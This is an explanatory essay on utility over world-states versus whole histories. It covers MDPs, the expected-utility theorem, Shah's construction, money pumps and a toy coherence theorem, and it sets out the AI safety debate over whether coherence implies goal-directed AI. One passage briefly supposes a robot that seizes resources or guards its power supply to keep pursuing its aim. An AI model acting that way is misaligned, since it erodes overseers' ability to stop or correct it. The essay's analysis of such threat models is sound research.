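# Utility over world-states and utility over whole histories: what each rules out

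## What does it mean to prefer states, and what to prefer whole histories?

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent (a person, firm or program) prefers. An outcome may be a world-state, which is a description of the world at one moment at some stated level of detail. It may also be a history, or "trajectory", which is the whole sequence of states from start to end, often including the agent's actions. Wanting to own a certain house is a preference about states, while wanting to have acquired it honestly is a preference about histories. Two worlds can be identical now, title deeds included, and still differ in how the owner got the house.

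Learning that an agent maximises utility tells us more about its behaviour if utility can depend only on states than if it can depend on whole histories. The research group AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories, since the function need only rank the history that actually happened above all others. By contrast, some behaviours fit no utility function over states alone.

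### A commuter's day

The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A commuter, for example, can be in one of two states, Home or Office. In either one she can take the bus, ride her bike or stay. The bike always gets her to the other place. The bus gets her there nine times in ten, and otherwise breaks down and leaves her where she was. She starts at Home and chooses twice, once early in the morning and once in the afternoon.

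A policy is a rule that says what she does in each situation. It is memoryless if it looks only at the current state, like the rule "bus from Home, bike from Office". Under that rule three histories are possible:

- Home, bus, Office, bike, Home, with probability 0.9.
- Home, bus, Home, bus, Office, with probability 0.09. The bus fails in the morning, works in the afternoon and leaves her at the office for the night.
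- Home, bus, Home, bus, Home, with probability 0.01.

A policy with a memory could avoid the second of these, since a commuter who remembers the breakdown can give up and stay in.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, usually scores histories with rewards. A Markov reward is a number at each step that depends only on the current state, or on the current state, action and next state. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at time t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose the employer sets a reward of 1 for the Office and 0 for Home, with γ = ½. The three histories then have returns of ½, ¼ and 0, and the policy has an expected return of 0.9 × ½ + 0.09 × ¼ = 0.4725. The best policy for this reward is to cycle in and never leave, which has a return of ½ +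 ¼ = ¾. The employer presumably did not intend this, but a reward that depends only on place is the same for a night at the Office as for a working day there.

### The expected-utility theorem

Each policy hands the commuter a lottery, meaning a list of possible results with a probability for each. The classical account of how preferences between lotteries should hang together comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states their theorem for a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. It has four axioms:

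- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true after one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

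An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's u multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility ¾.

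The theorem applies equally whether the outcomes are world-states or whole histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo uses this point to argue against the idea that the mathematics alone shows that capable agents have goals about world-states. He writes that no theorem of this family specifies what the outcomes must be, so the claim needs a further argument, and he knew of no compelling one. Ngo later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherent behaviour he had based on this distinction, though he still supported the broad argument. His observation about the theorem does not depend on those definitions, and readers can check it against the statement of the theorem above.

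Whether a person breaks the axioms can depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais described a famous pair of choices in the 1950s, and the encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for sure and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the sure money. The second choice is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay 2,400 dollars and one in which 33 tickets pay 2,500, with the rest paying nothing in both. Many people choose the gamble that pays 2,500. If outcomes are sums of money, anyone who chooses this way both times violates independence, because the two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and those tickets pay 2,400 dollars under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second.

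A common defence is that ending up with nothing is worse when one could have had 2,400 dollars for certain. If "nothing, after refusing a sure 2,400" counts as a separate outcome with a low enough utility, a utility function can fit both choices. But this outcome includes part of the person's history, because it depends on what they turned down as well as how much money they have at the end.

*Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, remarks that the accounts of decision theory its author had read leave the word "outcome" mostly undefined. It proposes defining an outcome as a complete description of the world, past, present and future, reduced to what matters to the agent's values. An outcome can then include as much history as the agent cares about. In the essay's example, Alice, a manager, wants to give Bob a bigger bonus because she could have recommended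 him for a project he would have loved, and did not. The essay allows this preference only if she can state it as a property of the world (the company could have moved Bob and decided not to) that does not depend on which agent is making the decision. This excludes her reason if she thinks she owes Bob something because she herself passed him over.

### Five domains for utility

In the table, h is a history of n steps with states s₀ to sₙ and actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁. The agent's observation at time t, oₜ, may contain less than the full state.

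| Domain | Utility of a history h | An everyday preference it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | U(h) = u(sₙ) | To be home at the end of the day, whatever came before |
| A reward on each state | U(h) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ), for t = 0 to n | To spend as much of a holiday as possible in the sun |
| A reward on state–action pairs or moves | U(h) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to n − 1 | To cycle rather than take the bus, even to the same place |
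| Observation histories | U(h) = u(o₀, o₁, …, oₙ) | To see the start of a film before its ending |
| Action-observation histories | U(h) = u(o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ) | To pay for dinner tonight if a friend paid last time |

The theorem gives a utility function over whatever we take the outcomes to be, whether final states or whole histories. If they are histories, utility can be any function of the whole sequence. The theorem does not imply that this function is a sum of rewards, one per step, discounted at a constant rate. That requires further axioms about preferences.

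That demand is standard in reinforcement learning. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows rewards to depend on states, state–action pairs or moves, but not on history, partly because the number of histories grows too fast with their length for an agent to learn a separate value for each. The commuter has only two possible final states and six state–action pairs. But each choice can turn out in four ways (the bus works, the bus fails, the bike, staying put), so starting from Home there are 16 possible histories of states and actions after two choices, and more than 10¹⁸ after thirty.

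The second domain in the table does not contain the first, so the domains are not nested in order. Suppose the commuter cares only about where she sleeps, with utility 1 if the day ends at Home and 0 if it ends at the Office. A day at work and a day in bed are then equally good, provided both end at Home. A reward of x for Home and y for Office, with γ = ½ as before, cannot reproduce these preferences. For the two days to tie, x + ½y + ¼x must equal x + ½x + ¼x, so y = x. But with equal rewards she no longer cares where she sleeps.

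Including the time in the state fixes this. If Home at night is a different state from Home at noon, the reward can be zero until the last moment and u(sₙ)/γⁿ then. If there is no discounting, a terminal state, which ends the process on arrival, also works, and it needs no clock. With discounting and a variable arrival time, a positive reward on arrival also gives the agent a reason to arrive early, which the final-state utility did not. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) already includes a clock. In its setting, only the state at a fixed final time has value, the earlier steps carry no reward, and the agent's action may depend on the time as well as the state.

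Converting rewards on states to rewards on moves avoids this problem. Each move receives the reward of the state it leads to, discounted by one step. This omits only the starting state's reward, which is the same for every history.

The ladder fails again at observation histories, because a utility over them cannot always express what a reward on states or moves can. Observation histories leave out actions, so if the commuter observes only where she is, a utility over her observation histories cannot reward her for cycling. They may also leave out parts of the state. A mother who wants her distant son to be well, and not just to receive cheerful letters from him, has a preference about states. If the letters may be false, no function of her observations can express that preference. When the agent observes the full state at every step, observation histories contain everything a reward on states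 needs, and adding the actions supplies what a reward on moves needs. Any utility over observation histories is also a utility over action-observation histories that ignores the actions.

### Goals that no snapshot settles

The case for allowing preferences over whole histories rests on goals that people recognisably have. Ngo describes a writer who wants her book to last so well that it finds a reader in each of the thousand years to come. You can't tell from the state of the world in any one year whether she has succeeded, because the traces of earlier readers may have been lost or somebody may have forged them.

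That rules out final-state utility. Whether it also rules out a sum of yearly rewards depends on what the writer wants. Suppose each state covers one year and records whether anyone read the book that year. A year with a reader scores 0 and a year without one scores −1, with no discounting. Complete success then scores 0 and every failure scores less, as it should. But this reward also ranks failures by their number of blank years, and a writer who wants all or nothing considers two blank years no worse than one. If a year with a reader scores a and a year without one scores b, her indifference requires 999a + b = 998a + 2b, so a = b. A thousand years of readers would then score no higher than failure, which contradicts her preference. After the first blank year, the all-or-nothing writer has no reason left to promote the book, while a writer with yearly rewards keeps promoting it.

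Ngo got his other example from Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher. A musician wants to play the whole of a great song, and playing the last note while falsely believing she had already played the rest would not satisfy her. Her memory is part of the present state, but in this case it is wrong. An accurate recording in the state would show whether she had played the rest, but then the state would include a record of the past. She wants the earlier notes to have sounded and to have played them herself, so her preference is over action-observation histories.

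One objection is that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, so a complete microscopic description of the present already fixes the past. Ngo grants this and limits his claim to the macroscopic level. He argues that expectations about advanced AI should not depend on such low-level features of physics, and that if the present does contain the whole past, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over histories. A definition of a world-state should therefore specify its level of detail.

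He also suggests that almost everyone is partly history-minded, since people who act on duties or virtues care about how things come about. His example of Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of services, each with limited time and resources, is weaker, because a clock and a fuel gauge in the state would show whether a service had kept to its limits. Tasks for learning programs can have the same form as the musician's goal. Abel and colleagues let a designer rank whole trajectories, such as preferring to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty.

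An agent with preferences over histories can want things that an agent with preferences over states cannot. To see the drawback of this freedom, we have to ask, for each row of the table, which policies no utility function of that form can make optimal.

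## If utility may depend on the whole history, is any behaviour ruled out?

Assuming that an agent maximises some utility function over action-observation histories (the last row of the table) rules out almost no behaviour. Rohin Shah showed this in a 2018 essay arguing that theorems about coherent preferences do not prove that advanced AI will pursue goals. A deterministic policy picks a single action after each possible history. For any such policy, we can score each step of a history 1 if the agent takes the action the policy picks at that point and 0 otherwise, and define the history's utility as the sum of these scores. An agent that follows the policy then maximises utility.

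### Why the construction works

Suppose the process lasts n steps, so no history can score more than n. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, however the environment responds, so it always scores n. An agent with some chance of acting differently has some chance of scoring n − 1 or less, so its expected utility is below n. The policy is therefore optimal, and strictly better than any policy that might act differently. The proof doesn't use the environment's probabilities, so the same utility function works in any environment with the same actions and observations.

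Under the commuter's rule from before, "bus from Home, bike from Office", all three possible histories score 2, including the one where the bus fails twice. If she cycles in the morning instead, she scores at most 1.

A simpler way to make a policy optimal is to give every history the same utility. Every policy then ties for best, and this works in every row of the table, including the one for final states. A more useful question is whether some utility function makes a policy strictly better than its rivals. Shah's utility function does this for any deterministic policy. It also covers more than the function AI Impacts described, which need not account for what the commuter would have done if the bus had broken down.

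One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches at random. Suppose a random number generator drives its motors, and the robot's observations include the numbers. It twitches left after an odd number and right after an even one, so its policy is deterministic. If the utility function adds 1 for each twitch that follows this rule, the robot maximises expected utility, though few people would say it has a goal.

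Shah answered that such a robot would not seize resources to keep twitching, because if it broke down, we could credit it with a utility function that favoured breaking down at that exact moment. A robot that tried to twitch as often as possible might well guard its power supply, but it would have a different policy.

One could also object that the twitching robot isn't intelligent, and that the worry was about intelligent machines. Shah replied that the robot could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that reflects what people choose to build. If "intelligent" already means "pursues goals", then intelligent machines pursue goals by definition.

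The construction is also a problem for inferring goals from behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes inverse reinforcement learning as a field that tries to deduce the utility an agent is effectively maximising. If utility can be any function of the action-observation history, Shah's function is always a correct answer. But we can write it down only if we already know the policy, so we can't use it to predict anything new.

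### When the agent can end the process

The proof assumed that every history has the same length. Suppose a machine can run for up to ten steps, and its policy is to switch itself off at the first step and, if it is still running after that, to hum. If the machine follows the policy, it scores 1 and the process ends. If it hums from the start, it scores 0 for the first step and 1 for each of the other nine, because from the second step on, humming follows the policy. Shah's sum is therefore higher for disobeying the policy at the first step (9) than for following it (1).

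With a discount factor of 0.9, disobedience still scores higher, by about 5.5 to 1. The problem disappears only when the discount factor is ½ or less, because the later scores then can't add up to more than the one the machine gave up.

Shah had cited *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) for an earlier version of the construction. In the comments on Shah's essay, one of that paper's co-authors suggested a repair. When the agent first departs from the policy, it scores 0 at that step and every later one. Any rival policy then does as well as the original until it first departs. From that step on, it earns nothing, while the original earns at least the score for that step. Shah replied that he had been assuming a process that never ends, where either version works.

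A simpler version assigns utility 1 to a whole history, regardless of its length, if every action in it agrees with the policy, and 0 otherwise.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses the idea more hopefully, to argue that a suitable reward exists for training an agent to do what its user intends. It proposes training a reward model on human feedback and then training the agent on the model's rewards. The paper defines H as the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends, and rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. If H is not empty, the paper argues, every optimal policy stays inside it. When chance plays a part, this needs a stronger condition, because H must allow for whatever the environment may do. For example, if H contained only histories in which the bus ran, a commuter who had to take the bus could not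 be sure of staying in H. The paper warns that a reward model may be unable to represent such a reward, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

### What a utility over histories still excludes

Shah's construction needs a deterministic policy. Suppose the robot's randomness is internal and leaves no trace in the history except the twitches. It twitches left or right once a second for an hour, with equal chances. Afterwards we can write down a utility function that counts the twitches that match the recorded sequence, and the robot's actual run scores 3,600. But the random policy isn't optimal for that function, because its expected score before the run was only 1,800, and a machine built to replay the sequence would have scored 3,600.

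No utility function over histories can make a randomised policy strictly better than every deterministic one. Following a randomised policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random before the start, by drawing one action for each possible history. The randomised policy's expected utility is the average over the deterministic policies it might draw, so it cannot exceed that of the best one. It can tie with the best deterministic policy only if every policy in the draw is optimal. The argument assumes that a policy matters only through the probabilities it gives to histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the same assumption when it derives preferences over policies from preferences over distributions of histories.

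A mother with one sweet and two children may strictly prefer choosing between them at random to giving the sweet to either child outright. If she chooses at random in her head, and the history contains only who got the sweet, expected utility cannot represent her preference. If she tosses a real coin, the toss becomes part of the history, and "toss the coin and follow the result" is a deterministic policy that Shah's construction can make uniquely best.

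Some objectives in machine learning favour randomness for its own sake. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One is the expected value of an arbitrary function of the history. Another, regularised reinforcement learning, subtracts from each reward a term that depends on the policy's own action probabilities. Suppose this term gives a bonus for entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and the commuter chooses once between bus and bike, which have equal rewards. Choosing by a fair coin flip earns a bonus of ln 2, about 0.69, and a fixed choice earns none. Under a utility over histories, the coin flip has expected utility ½U(bus) + ½U(bike), which cannot exceed the larger of U(bus) and U(bike).

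Subramani and colleagues consider only memoryless policies, and among those a utility over histories can favour one that randomises. For example, a café customer whose situation looks the same every day might want to have tried both tea and coffee by the end of the week. A memoryless deterministic policy orders the same drink every time. Tossing a coin each day does better. Alternating between the drinks also does better and is deterministic, but it requires memory.

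More behaviour is ruled out if the history leaves out actions. Two policies that produce the same observations with the same probabilities must then have the same expected utility, however differently the agent acts. If the commuter observes only where she is, taking the bus is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of the bike's result and a 0.1 chance of the result of staying put. The value of the bus therefore lies between the values of the other two options, at every point in a day of any length. No utility over the places she has been can make her prefer the bus to both. She will take it only if she is indifferent between all three, even though her rule is deterministic.

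We can also decide in advance which histories count as the same outcome. If two hour-long sequences of twitches count as the same outcome whenever they differ only in the order of lefts and rights, no utility function over outcomes can assign a higher utility to the robot's actual order than to any other.

Once the outcomes are fixed, choices from different menus can test whether an agent's behaviour fits a utility function. Suppose we offer an agent ten complete histories in pairs. There are 45 pairs, which allow 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, patterns of choice. Leaving ties aside, a utility function can produce only the patterns that follow a ranking of the ten histories. There are about 3.6 million such rankings, so about one pattern in ten million fits. The test requires putting the agent in the same situation 45 times, which isn't possible with a person, but a researcher can restart a program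 from a saved state and change the options.

The test fails if the menu counts as part of the outcome. The agent sees what is on offer, so its action-observation history already contains the menu. "A when I could have had B" and "A when I could have had C" are then different histories, and Shah's construction fits even an agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Redescribing the outcomes made the Allais choices consistent with expected utility in the same way. To exclude these preferences, we have to assume beforehand that the rejected options don't matter, and the expected-utility theorem doesn't justify that assumption.

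Physical limits exclude some policies too. A commuter whose action after each possible history was unrelated to the others would need a table of more than 10¹⁷ entries to cover thirty choices. The co-author who proposed the repair argued that, because of such limits, real intelligent systems must be more orderly than the mathematics requires. Shah accepted the broader point but noted that the randomly twitching robot, which needs no table, is still possible.

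### Did the construction miss its target?

Few people dispute that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to histories, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions as a known difficulty. The dispute is about whether anyone had argued otherwise.

Shah was answering reasoning he drew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to this reasoning, an agent much more intelligent than we are would have removed any incoherence we could notice, so we should model it as an expected-utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah objected that the twitching robot is also such a maximiser, so something other than coherence must account for the danger. He later added that in a world without chance, the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences,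 and that it would be very odd if a threat to humanity followed from transitivity.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the theorem does not imply goal-directed behaviour, but thought Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. She read Yudkowsky as starting from an agent that pursues goals and concluding that expected utility is the right way to model it. She conceded that this conclusion is weak without further restrictions, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions. Other readers observed that Yudkowsky's examples are about states of the world, where Shah's function cannot be used.

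Shah agreed that the intended argument was about states. He objected that readers came away thinking the theorem had established that argument, when its restriction to states rests on intuition. He also doubted that the restriction would be enough unless the states recorded only features that humans care about. Yudkowsky has since answered that training on outcomes would remove preferences for pointless histories, but this claim about training doesn't follow from the axioms.

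*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the theorem and goal-directedness. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where "goal-directed" means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's construction refutes the claim that every coherent agent must behave this way, but not the weaker claim that there is a "force" towards such behaviour. *Math for AI safety* still defines utility on whole trajectories, but it goes beyond the axioms to explain why we should expect maximisers, suggesting that competition may favour agents that others can model well as pursuing an objective.

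The two sides came closest to agreement when discussing *E. coli*. One critic pointed out that the bacterium has limited energy and has to find food, so a coherence theorem that treats energy as the resource makes predictions about how it swims, and those predictions could be wrong. Shah agreed that the theorems make predictions once we know what a particular system needs and what it can waste. His objection was to applying them to an agent about which we know only that it is intelligent. Yudkowsky's illustration of incoherence, a traveller who repeatedly pays to go round in a circle, also depends on such knowledge, because it assumes that she cares about where she is and not about the trip.

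## When does going round in circles count against an agent?

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She ends up where she began, with $150 less. The fares come from *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI safety. In that version, the loop starts in Berkeley. The article credits the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described a driver who goes round Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley and wastes only time and energy.

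### The money pump

The traveller is supposed to have circular preferences. She prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, each strongly enough to pay $50. Such preferences violate transitivity, one of the four axioms of the expected-utility theorem.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of how a sensible person might come to have cyclic preferences. Someone drinking coffee can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar for the sake of her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers three because she likes her coffee sweet.

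To see what is wrong with the traveller's purchases, suppose she has a utility function u that depends only on where she is and how much money she has left. If she starts with m dollars and each ride is an improvement, then:

- u(San Jose, m − 50) > u(San Francisco, m)
- u(Berkeley, m − 100) > u(San Jose, m − 50)
- u(San Francisco, m − 150) > u(Berkeley, m − 100)

Together these imply that u(San Francisco, m − 150) > u(San Francisco, m), so she would rather be in San Francisco with less money. If she prefers more money to less, no such function exists. Someone can keep selling her rides and collecting the fares, hence the name "money pump".

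The argument doesn't determine where she should live, since any of the six possible rankings of three cities would spare her the loss. But it works only if she wants the money and doesn't care about the ride. Arbital states the first assumption openly. As Gustafsson notes, there is nothing irrational about losing money if you don't prefer having more of it. A tourist getting rid of foreign coins before flying home may be happy to pay for a pointless tram ride.

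Yudkowsky's fuller essay on Arbital, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), replaces the cities with pizza toppings and charges a penny for only one of three swaps. In a footnote, he says that anyone who doesn't care about the penny can think of it as the time spent moving slices around. He also paraphrases Omohundro's example, concluding that with circular preferences "you're going to waste a lot of time on taxi rides".

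A traveller who looks ahead might not waste any money. Suppose she knows that there will be at most three offers, and that they stop as soon as she refuses one. Once in Berkeley, she would pay to return to San Francisco. So when she is in San Jose, accepting the ride to Berkeley would lead her back to San Francisco, and she prefers San Jose to San Francisco. She therefore pays $50 to go to San Jose and stays there. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump in this way, but describes another pump that it doesn't defeat.

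In this version, adapted to the three cities, a dealer makes up to three offers while she is in San Francisco, and the first one she accepts is the last:

1. For $50, he will leave her where she is.
2. If she refuses, he will take her to Berkeley for free.
3. If she refuses again, he will take her to San Jose for free.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers San Jose to San Francisco. The second offer is therefore a choice between Berkeley and San Jose, and she would choose Berkeley. That makes the first offer a choice between San Francisco for $50 and Berkeley, so she pays the $50. She could have stayed in San Francisco for free by refusing all three.

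Her circular preferences have now cost her money and left her where she started. They can be irrational even if nobody sees her travel in a circle, and someone who does travel in a circle doesn't necessarily have such preferences.

The money pump is also separate from the expected-utility theorem. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem does not mention exploitation or dominated strategies (those that do worse than some available alternative). The theorem describes agents who satisfy the axioms, while the money pump is a reason to think agents should satisfy them.

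### Stopping at the best place

Suppose first that only the final state matters. Both plans end in San Francisco, but she has m dollars if she stays and m − 150 if she takes the circuit. Staying is therefore better, whatever she thinks of the three cities. This is a simple case of a general theorem about what final-state utility excludes. If the rides were free and she didn't mind the time, the two plans would tie.

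With a reward on each state, she is paid for every day along the way, so it is less obvious that she should stop. Let a day in San Francisco be worth 3, a day in San Jose 2 and a day in Berkeley 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. The rides are free, since fares would only make travelling worse. If she stays in San Francisco for ever, her return is

3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

If she starts in San Francisco and cycles forever, she earns 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61 on the first lap. Each later lap is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 times the one before, so her return is 5.61/(1 − 0.729), or about 20.7.

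The same is true for any rewards on states, as long as the agent can stay in each state and keep collecting its reward. Let r* be the highest reward on the circuit. An agent that stays in the best state gets r* at every step, and cycling never gives more than r* at any step. An agent that starts elsewhere can follow the circuit to the best state and stop there. It earns the same as a cycling agent until it arrives, and at least as much at every step afterwards. Perpetual cycling is therefore never strictly better than stopping at the best state, and it ties only if every state on the circuit has the same reward.

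From San Jose, for example, the traveller should pass through Berkeley and stay in San Francisco, for a return of 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 27.2. If she cycles from San Jose instead, she gets about 19.7, slightly less than the 20 she would get by never leaving.

The proof requires the option to stay, but not discounting. Ngo assumes an endless process with no discounting, in which both returns are infinite, but staying in San Francisco still averages 3 a day and cycling only 2. He also assumes the option to stay when he interprets the trip as a sign of incoherent preferences over states.

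### When the best plan is a loop

Suppose the traveller likes trains, and each ride earns her a bonus b on top of the value of the day. Cycling from San Francisco is then worth about 20.7 + 10b, while staying there is still worth 30. If b is more than about 0.93, cycling for ever is strictly the best plan. The rewards are still Markov because the bonus depends only on the current move.

Even the original fares can make sense this way. If she would pay up to $60 for the pleasure of each ride and a ride costs $50, she gains $10 worth of pleasure every time and should keep riding while her money lasts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a similar case of a chess player who wants to win but also enjoys an unusual situation on move 23. He suggests modelling this by giving each stage of the game its own utility and adding them up.

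Cycling can also be best when only states have rewards, if the agent can't stay where it is. If the trains run one way round the three cities and the traveller may not stay overnight, she can only keep going round. If she can also ride back, her best plan is still a loop, between San Francisco and San Jose, worth (3 + 0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.81), or about 25.3.

If there are finitely many states and chance plays no part, every memoryless deterministic policy ends in a loop, the shortest of which is staying put. The agent eventually returns to a state it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself.

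An agent can stay in the same place while the state changes. Imagine a forager with three berry bushes, all ripe at the start. She can visit one bush a day, and a bush she has picked is ripe again three days later. A day with berries is worth 1 and a day without is worth 0, with the same discount factor as before. If she goes round the bushes, she eats every day and her return is 10. If she waits at one bush, she eats every third day and her return is 1/(1 − 0.729), or about 3.7.

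This doesn't contradict the proof about stopping at the best state, because the state has to record which bushes are ripe, and picking a bush changes the state even if the forager doesn't move. A night watchman who checks three doors in turn is similar, because the risk at each door grows with the time since he last checked it. Someone who recorded only which door he was at might conclude that he preferred each door to the one before.

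A trip to gather information can look equally pointless. Ngo notes that going from a good state to a bad one and back in order to learn something counts as incoherent unless the agent's memory is part of the state. (Once memory is included, one may object that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state.)

If utility can depend on the whole history, liking round trips is enough to make a circuit an agent's best option. Writing for AI Impacts, Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She wanted to visit Paris for a while and then go home, even though the airline could claim to have money-pumped her.

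Markov rewards can justify cycling forever more easily than they can justify a single lap that ends at home. Suppose the state records only which city the traveller is in, and the process never ends. If one lap followed by staying at home is better than never leaving, then she faces the same choice when she returns, and another lap is better again. If it is worse, she should never leave. A single lap can therefore be optimal only if it ties with both staying at home and cycling forever. To strictly prefer it, she needs a state that records the trip or a utility function over histories.

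| What has value | Can she stay? | Can perpetual cycling be optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| The final place and the money left | Yes | No. Each circuit leaves her $150 poorer in the same place |
| Each state | Yes | Only as a tie, if all states on the circuit have equal rewards and travel is free |
| Each state and each ride | Yes | Yes. In the example, a ride must be worth more than about 0.93 |
| Each state | No | Yes, if no better loop is available |
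| Each state, including which bushes are ripe | In the same place, but not in the same state | Yes. Going round earns 10 and waiting about 3.7 |
| The whole history | Yes or no | Yes, if she likes going round enough |

For the first row, the process must end at some point, so "perpetual" means cycling until then.

Whether a cycle is evidence of incoherence therefore depends on what the agent's utility is defined over and which actions it can take. Knowing that the agent maximises a Markov reward isn't enough to tell, because such a reward can depend on moves, and even a reward that depends only on states permits cycles if the agent can't stay where it is.

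### Telling a tourist from a victim

As with the menus discussed earlier, describing the outcomes finely enough can make any circular preference disappear. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

That seems to protect the traveller who enjoys trains, since rationality doesn't seem to require her to be indifferent to a pleasant journey. It doesn't protect someone who cares only that she turned down a better deal, a preference that Gustafsson argues is irrational. But then the rule for dividing outcomes depends on a view about what people may reasonably care about, which the money pump doesn't provide.

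Omohundro's examples show how easily an agent can be judged by the wrong standard. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls a system exploited when it uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return. In his earlier talk, though, he described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. He counted this as a flaw in the bird's preferences because it wasn't living better or producing more offspring. Those are natural selection's standards, which the bird may not share. If it wanted to drive away a real rival, it also failed by its own standard, but because it had a false belief about the reflection. In either case, the bird's behavior can be explained without circular preferences.

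Grace argues that behaviour alone can't settle such cases, because whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has. In her example for AI Impacts, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy to be there, and the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is likely to drive off once the couple resolves the argument.

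We can help distinguish the possible explanations by changing the offer. Before the traveller boards the first train, we could offer to cancel the circuit and let her keep the $150. She should accept if she cares only about where she ends up and how much money she has, even if she would have bought each ride when offered separately, but she should refuse if she wants the journey. The forager would refuse to stay at one bush under the usual conditions, but should agree if we promised to bring her ripe berries there every day.

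## Which policies cannot be optimal for any valuation of final states?

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by Wentworth and Lorell, takes a policy, finds the final state it reaches from each possible starting state, and tests whether any valuation of those final states would make the policy optimal. For some policies, the only valuation that works gives every final state the same value, which makes every other policy optimal too. Unlike a money-pump argument, the theorem doesn't require a trader, a payment, or an agent who wants to keep her money.

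As before, only the state at a fixed final time T has value, and the policy may depend on the time as well as the state. The environment is a deterministic MDP, so the current state and action determine the next state. Here, an optimal policy must do as well as possible from every state at every time, including those it would never reach from its usual start.

A single run can never show that a policy fits no valuation of final states, because the run is optimal for a valuation that gives 1 to the state where it ended and 0 to every other state. We also have to know what the policy would do from other starting states.

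### Working backwards from the end

Let u(s) be the value of ending in state s, and let V(s, t) be the highest value the agent can still reach from state s at time t. At the end, V(s, T) = u(s). At any earlier time,

V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach in one step.

So we can calculate V for the last step but one, then for the step before that, and so on back to the start.

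An earlier essay by Wentworth, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, illustrates this with a number game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99. On each turn she can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or use a fourth move that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that would leave the range does nothing, and only the final number counts. Suppose the value of each final number is the number itself, and she holds 24 with two turns left. If she adds 2, she can finish with 28 at most. If she subtracts 1, she gets 23, which the fourth move turns into 70. So 24 has a value of 70 with two turns left.

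Let V be the value of the best final state still reachable from a given state. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest V available. V then stays the same from step to step, so the policy ends in a final state at least as good as any other it could have reached.

### The theorem as a graph

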